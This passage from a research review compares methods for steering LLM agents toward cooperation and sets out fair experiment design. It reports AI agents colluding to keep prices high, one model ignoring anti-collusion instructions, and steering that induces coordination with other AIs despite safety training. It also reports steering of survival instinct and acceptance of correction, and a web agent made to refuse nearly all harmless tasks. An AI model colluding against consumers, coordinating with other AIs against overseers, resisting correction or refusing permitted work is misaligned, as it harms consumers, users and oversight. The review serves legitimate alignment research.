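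Collusion also depends on which agents meet. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two similar, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, while differences between agents generally weakened collusion. A difference in model size alone did not stop it, as a 32-billion-parameter model set a high price and a 14-billion-parameter model followed. These agents did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion, so the failure of such instructions in DeepSeek-R1 may not apply to every model. If differences do weaken collusion, giving all sellers the same cooperation vector might strengthen it, although none of these studies tested this.

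Researchers have also steered models directly towards coordinating with other AI systems. In early work, Panickssery and colleagues used a mean-difference vector to make Llama 2 13B Chat favour coordination more in its answers to multiple-choice questions. Darm and Riccardi (2025), in *HSI*, report that earlier vectors did not reliably produce this behaviour in Llama 2, but that intervening on individual attention heads could induce it despite the model's safety training. A model's resistance to one kind of steering is therefore poor evidence that it will resist another. Neither study tested the model with a second agent to coordinate with.

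### Changing the rules instead of the agents

An operator who wants more cooperation can also change the game the agents play. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They told six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points, and had them play in every combination.

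- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent history. A fuller version includes the history of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose their move, and they know its plan in advance.
- **Contracts:** players can agree to payments between them that depend on what each one does.

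In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 2 points each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If a contract makes a lone defector give its partner 2 points, the defector ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does, so a selfish agent should cooperate.

Repetition encourages cooperation because defecting now can lower a player's score in later rounds. If there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, a game lasts five rounds on average. Two players who each cooperate until the other defects score an average of 10 points each. Against such a partner, a player that defects from the start scores 3 points in the first round and an average of 4 over the rest, or 7 in total.

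The next table gives average payoffs across the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when all players defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced the others.

| Rules | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
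| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the unchanged games, most models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated, and its average payoff was −0.13, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. Selection then eliminated it. An agent steered to cooperate unconditionally would face the same selection pressure. With the payoffs from the tit-for-tat example, if a share x of all agents always cooperate and the rest always defect, a cooperator earns an average of 3x per round and a defector earns 1 + 4x. The defector earns more at every value of x, so operators would have a reason to switch the steering off.

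Changing the rules avoids this problem because it makes cooperation the more rewarding choice. It also works with commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot change. But contracts need someone to enforce the payments, and mediation needs a mediator that all players trust. Repeating the game with the same partner needs neither, but reputation, which plays the same role when partners change, was much less effective. Steering remains an option where an operator controls the agents but not the rules.

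Tewolde and colleagues did not steer any models, so their scores can't be used to compare rule changes with steering. They also warn that better cooperation among agents can mean collusion against everyone else, and an enforceable contract could sustain a price-fixing agreement as well as a beneficial one.

New rules also don't protect every agent from exploitation. Under contracts, Claude earned an average of 0.56, while the two versions of Gemini averaged 1.06 and 1.14, more than they would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. An agent steered towards generosity could similarly accept contracts that give away most of the gains from cooperation.

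## Direct comparisons and what a fair one requires

Most studies of steering test only one method, and each uses its own model, task and steering strength, so their results do not show which method is best. A few studies test several methods side by side. None of these involves steered agents playing each other, but they show how much a ranking depends on the task, the tuning and the prompts used for comparison.

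### AxBench

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025 to compare ways of making a model work a given concept into its answers. They used two layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of autoencoder features. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it. The Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses to other instructions.

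Each steered model then answered ten new instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the method on the other five. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

s = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a fluent and helpful answer that leaves out the concept scores 0.

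The table averages the two layers in each model. Detection is the AUROC for recognising text that contains the concept, averaged over both models.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuned edits to activations (LoReFT) | | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned weights (LoRA) | | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
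| Mean difference | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Optimised vector, promotion loss | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Prompting matched LoReFT in the smaller model but far outperformed it in the larger one. If larger models generally follow instructions better, prompting is a harder baseline for steering to beat in those models.

The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but scored less than half as high on steering, which fits the trade-off Sadeghi and Becker found between the two directions. Features showed a similar gap between detection and steering. When Wu and colleagues picked each feature by how well it separated the training examples rather than by its label, average detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92 but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

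The training data may have made the mean difference and the probe perform worse. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so both vectors could partly encode the difference between the two models' writing styles. The ranking also varies from concept to concept. The mean difference beat the autoencoder feature on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half.

### How later work changed the ranking

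In AxBench, the two kinds of vector that Wu and colleagues trained through the model ranked at opposite ends of the steering methods, so "optimised vectors" have no single rank. The low score for the promotion loss also depended on the training recipe. AxBench trained those vectors at a strength of 1 and applied them at other strengths. Wu, Yu and colleagues used the same loss but varied the strength during training and searched more widely for good settings. Their vectors averaged 0.65 over the same four layers, compared with 0.03 in AxBench. Their preference loss, RePS, reached 0.76 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, slightly above AxBench's prompting score of 0.70 for that layer's concepts.

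Autoencoder features improved too. Arad and colleagues kept only features that strongly promote their own tokens, and scored 0.55 and 0.47 at the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, where AxBench had reported 0.19 and 0.14. Part of this gain did not come from their filter, because their rerun without it scored 0.29 and 0.39. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judging model could explain the discrepancy between this rerun and AxBench's results. At the second layer, the discrepancy is larger than AxBench's gap between features and the mean difference.

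The filter also drops concepts whose features steer poorly, while the other methods are scored on all 500. This matters to someone who needs a vector for cooperation, because they can't switch to an easier concept.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the features instead. They looked for features that fire often in Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and rarely in other posts. They kept the best matches, up to 50 per forum. On several forums, the features then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting also scored higher with these simpler labels and still outperformed the features. The selection again favours concepts that the autoencoder represents well.

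Jørgensen and Hansen noticed that the judging model sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to text that clearly matched the label. With a harmonic mean, one such error reduces the overall score for that answer to 0.

Prompting results have been easier to reproduce. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a score of 1.079 for its own prompts on Gemma-2-9B, almost identical to AxBench's. But scores from different tasks are not comparable, even when they use the same formula. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026), which steers answers towards different levels of cognitive complexity, the mean difference scored 0.75 on one level, three times the method's average on AxBench. A vector optimised on the full activations scored 0.91 on the same level, and one optimised on sparse features scored 0.95.

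AxBench is weak evidence about steering models to cooperate. Its concepts come from automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues say are often about individual tokens and miss higher-level abstractions. It also tests whether steering makes a model mention a topic in every answer, which is unusual behaviour, whereas most models already cooperate some of the time.

### Mean differences and probes on questions about coordination

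Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared methods on seven behaviours, including willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They also give a theoretical reason to prefer the mean difference. Let D = h⁺ − h⁻ be the difference between a pair's positive and negative activations, and let μ be the average of D. They ask which single vector v, added to every negative activation, brings it closest to its positive partner. The average squared error is

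E‖D − v‖² = E‖D − μ‖² + ‖μ − v‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on v, and the second is zero when v = μ. The mean difference therefore has the smallest error.

This proof covers only activations and doesn't show how the agent will behave. It would hold even if some entries of the activation mattered more than others, because the average minimises any fixed weighting of the squared errors. The weakness is the goal of copying the activations of cooperative examples. An operator wants the agent to cooperate, and matching those activations may be unnecessary for that, or may also copy things unrelated to cooperation.

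Im and Li tested the vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. For multiple-choice questions, they chose each vector's multiplier, up to 3, on separate validation questions. They also had GPT-4 rate written answers from 1 to 10, and recorded the difference in rating between adding and subtracting each vector. The table's last column gives the change in the wanted answer's probability, using only multiple-choice questions on which the unsteered model already favoured that answer. Each cell lists the mean difference first and the probe second.

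| Behaviour | Probability of wanted answer | Difference in written rating | Change where already favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 69%, 42% | 0.22, −0.10 | −9, +9 points |
| Accepting correction | 86%, 79% | 2.28, 7.58 | −44, +11 points |
| Refusal | 88%, 79% | 0.40, 0.00 | −34, +3 points |
| Claims of self-awareness | 65%, 40% | 0.76, 0.00 | −21, +1 points |
| Survival instinct | 62%, 43% | 0.89, 1.46 | −53, +7 points |
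| Wealth-seeking | 64%, 56% | 0.44, 2.52 | −24, +10 points |

The mean difference did best on every multiple-choice test, including the seventh behaviour, a choice in a decision-theory puzzle. However, the comparison may have been unfair to the probe. Im and Li scaled the probe's vector to one standard deviation of the activations along its direction, which made it much shorter than the mean difference, and then capped both multipliers at 3. In their plots for accepting correction, the two vectors pointed in similar directions, so some of the gap could come from weaker steering with the probe.

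For written answers, the probe did better on three of the seven behaviours. On multiple-choice coordination questions, the average probability of the coordinating answer was 14% with the mean difference subtracted and 69% with it added. In written answers, switching from subtraction to addition changed the coordination rating by only 0.22 points. The written test used a multiplier of 1 and new vectors, so the two effects are not directly comparable, but multiple-choice answers can't replace a test of what an agent would write to a partner.

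The last column is the most relevant to agents. For all seven behaviours, when the model already favoured the wanted answer, the mean difference made that answer less likely, while the probe made it more likely. One explanation is overshooting. If negative examples lie at −1 along some direction and positive ones at 1, the mean difference adds 2, which takes a positive example to 3. The later layers may never have received such an activation in training. A vector meant to make defectors cooperate could disrupt an agent that was already about to cooperate, which is a reason to test gated versions of each method.

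### Lotteries and ultimatums in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts, autoencoder features and probes on economic choices made by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the lottery, 40 agents separately chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50% chance of winning a prize, which varied from 10 to 180 tokens. An agent that maximised its average payoff would switch to the gamble when the prize passed 100 tokens. The table gives the prize at which the agents switched.

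| Method | Switching point |
|---|---|
| No intervention | About 125 tokens |
| Prompt with a risk-taking persona | 20 |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 140 |
| Prompt with six worked examples and reasoning | 97–101 |
| Two risk-related features, strengthened | About 50 |
| Linear probe | 30–200, depending on strength |

The persona moved choices further than the features did, but Fan and colleagues claim that steering gives finer control. Telling the agents to be "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made them gamble for as little as 20 to 25 tokens. Strengthening the features by smaller amounts moved the switching point to between 65 and 75 tokens. With the probe, Fan and colleagues could hit a chosen switching point to within about 2 tokens on average.

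They searched for the probe strength that produced each target, but their prompts were personas, reasoning instructions and worked examples. None simply told the agent to gamble when the prize exceeded 70 tokens. Such an instruction might give equally precise control without access to the activations.

The probe may also represent something other than attitude to risk. Fan and colleagues varied the prize, recorded the model's choice and trained the probe to predict that choice from the last token of the prompt. The model gambles when the prize is large, so a probe could predict its choices well by detecting a large prize. Adding the probe's vector might make the agent act as though the prize were larger, which would also shift the switching point smoothly. Testing the same vector on gambles with a fixed prize and varying odds would help separate the two explanations.

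The Ultimatum Game results favour steering less. Without intervention, the lowest offer the agents accepted was about 30 of 100 tokens. A persona prompt lowered this minimum to 10, and varying the mix of worked examples with reasoning moved it between about 10 and 40. Fan and colleagues set the probe targets between 30 and 60, so these results show that steering can make the agents more demanding, but not whether it can make them more accepting.

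The experiment counts accepting an offer as altruism, but a purely selfish player would accept any positive offer, because rejecting it earns nothing. Acceptance therefore measures tolerance of unequal splits, and a more tolerant agent is not necessarily more cooperative. No second agent responded to these choices, and the main results do not measure side effects on other tasks.

Strong prompts beat feature steering on both of the study's creative tasks. When the model had to list uses for a brick, asking it to reason first raised its creativity rating by 1.52 points on a 10-point scale, while strengthening three creativity features lowered it by 0.23.

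### Directions for correct reasoning

All the methods can fail on the same task. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles in which it combines six numbers to reach a target. The model can backtrack when it reaches a dead end. Near the end of a solution, a probe predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right.

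Nwadike and colleagues then tried to improve the answers with three kinds of vector, all scaled to length one. They chose settings on validation problems and ran each of 256 test problems with and without steering. The mean-difference vector, at its best, corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four right ones, while the optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three. Adding the probe's direction in all 22 attention heads corrected three and spoiled seven. If steering were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the time. Steering at randomly chosen attention heads gave no consistent improvement either.

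The small numbers are still informative because each problem serves as its own control. A net gain of one answer in 256 is 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a large improvement from the mean difference is unlikely in this configuration.

Nwadike and colleagues trained the optimised vector to make correct final answers more likely when the answer was already supplied, but this did not carry over to solutions the model had to generate itself. A cooperation vector trained on single moves could fail in the same way over a full game.

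The model is tiny, and solving a puzzle differs from choosing to cooperate. A fixed steering vector can make a model favour one of two available moves, but it can't easily supply a missing calculation. The result is therefore more relevant to cooperation that depends on reasoning, such as working out whether a partner has kept a complicated agreement, than to a simple choice between moves.

### Results by method

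The next table collects results for each method, including results from studies that tested only one method. An empty cell means the result is missing, not that it is zero.

| Method and study | Data needed | Access needed | Effect on cooperation | Side effects | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (Panickssery and colleagues) | None | Text only | Probability of coordinating answer: 22% → 34% | | Llama 2 13B, multiple choice |
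| Mean difference (Sun and Zhang) | 50 dilemmas, ten instructions each | Activations | Gift out of $100: $15 → $55 | Less coherent text at higher strengths | Qwen 2.5-7B, one round, no second agent |
| Mean difference, clamped (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos) | Paired game histories | Activations | Probability of cooperating: 0.39 → 0.93 | None visible in eight tokens of text | Llama-3-8B, next move only |
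| Personality vector (Ong and colleagues) | Contrasting prompts | Activations | Cooperation with a constant defector: 0% → 44% | Broken announcements: 70% → 0–10% | Mistral-Nemo, ten rounds |
| Linear probe (Im and Li) | Paired answers | Activations | Probability of coordinating answer: 42%, against 69% for the mean difference | | Llama 2 7B, multiple choice |
| Linear probe (Hahm and colleagues) | 1,840 labelled instructions | Activations | | Harmless tasks refused: 0% → 98% | Llama-3.1-8B web agent |
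| Optimised vector (Goyal and Daumé) | 256 examples | Activations and gradients | | Academic accuracy: 62% → 33% | Qwen-2.5-7B, single model |
| Autoencoder feature (Chojnacki) | A trained autoencoder, no labelled examples | Activations | Defection: 70% → 47% | Answers still valid | Llama-3-8B, one move after a scripted history |

The table has no cooperation figure for optimised vectors because the abstract of Huh and Mohapatra's γ-Bench study gives no scores. The other figures can't be used to rank the methods because the rows differ in model, task and measure. A gift of $55 can't be compared with a probability of 0.93, for example, and only one row comes from a repeated game with an opponent. Ranking the methods would require a new experiment that runs all of them on the same agents.

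### The same examples and the same tuning effort

Such an experiment could start with the same collection of recorded games for every method. The mean difference and the probe would use the activations before each decision, labelled by what the agent then did. The optimised vector would use the moves as target responses. Researchers could also use the games to choose an autoencoder feature, and put some of the games in a prompt as worked examples. If a method needs other data, as an autoencoder does, the report should state how much.

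Each method should also get the same number of tuning trials. A trial might be one combination of layer and strength for a vector, or one wording for a prompt. The improvement in AxBench's optimised vectors from 0.03 to 0.65 shows how much an unsuitable training recipe can understate a method's performance. Computing time should be reported separately, because a trial that trains a vector takes longer than one that averages stored activations.

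The games used for tuning can't also provide the final result. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 settings that have no effect, with 50 independent moves each and a true cooperation rate of 50%. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best of the 20 will be about 63% on average. In new games, the same setting would average 50%.

### An equal side-effect budget

Holding side effects equal can reverse a ranking. In an example with invented numbers, method A raises cooperation by 30 percentage points with a divergence on neutral text of K = 0.05 nats, and method B raises it by 40 points with K = 0.20 nats.

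For small pushes, K grows with the square of the steering strength. If the gain in cooperation grows in proportion to the strength, it is therefore proportional to √K. At A's budget, B would gain

40 × √(0.05/0.20) = 40 × 0.5 = 20 points

A is then the better method by 10 points, although B had the larger headline result.

The square-root rule is only an approximation. Cooperation can't rise above 100%, so gains level off, and B might already have gained most of its 40 points by K = 0.05. Experimenters should measure each method at several strengths and compare the curves at the same K, instead of extrapolating from one point. They can also measure K for a prompt by placing it before the neutral text and measuring how much the model's predictions change.

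Equal K does not guarantee equal damage to the task, so experimenters should also check the steered agents on payoffs, recent moves, tool use and other safety behaviour. They should repeat these checks for every model, since SteeringSafety found side effects that reversed direction between models.

### Strong prompts and random directions

Comparing steering with a weak prompt makes steering look better than it is. In the lottery, changing one word of the prompt could take its effect from none to extreme, so a single persona is not an adequate control. The comparison should include a prompt written by a language model, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a direct statement of the strategy, such as "cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move". If ordinary code can carry out that strategy, the comparison should also include a code-based player.

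Random directions show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model. Experimenters should give them the same K as the vector under test and try both signs. With 19 random directions, each scored by its better sign, a vector that is no better than random has at most a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all. With only three, as in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's study, that chance can be as high as 1 in 4.

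### Unseen opponents, neutral labels and separate scores

The final games should use opponents that played no part in training or tuning. A useful set would include a constant cooperator, a constant defector, tit-for-tat, a player that defects after gaining the agent's trust, and unsteered models from other families. The experimenter should report how often the agent cooperates after each kind of opponent move, and both players' payoffs, so that readers can see any exploitation.

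The action names should be neutral, and both the names and the order of the options should change between matches. This tests whether a vector does more than promote the word "Cooperate". Some matches should also use a different story with the same payoffs, such as an investment or a shared task.

The harness should record the moves directly. Any model that rates the explanations should do so without affecting the cooperation score, because explanations and moves can differ, as they did under Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector. The harness should also count invalid answers separately. If the experimenter leaves them out, a vector that makes half the answers unusable could still appear to produce perfect cooperation.

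### How many matches

Many apparent differences between methods could be due to chance. Suppose an experimenter runs 50 matches with each of two methods, and the cooperation rates are near 50%. If each match gives one independent result, either cooperation or defection, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) ≈ 0.20

or about 20 percentage points. The 10-point lead of method A over method B would be well within it.

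Playing ten rounds per match does not turn 50 results into 500. An early defection can set off retaliation that lasts for the rest of the match, so the rounds are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a margin of about 6 points. If the correlation between any two rounds of a match is 0.5, the 500 rounds carry about as much information as 91 independent ones:

500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 91

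The margin is then about 15 points, but it returns to 20 if every match settles into all cooperation or all defection. The simplest safe approach is to calculate one cooperation rate per match and treat the match as the unit of analysis.

Detecting a true difference of 10 points with 80% probability would take about 390 independent matches per method in the all-or-nothing case. Running both methods against the same opponents, with the same payoffs and random seeds, can reduce this number, as the paired puzzle results suggest. The reduction will probably be smaller in long games, because two matches that start identically can diverge after a single different move.
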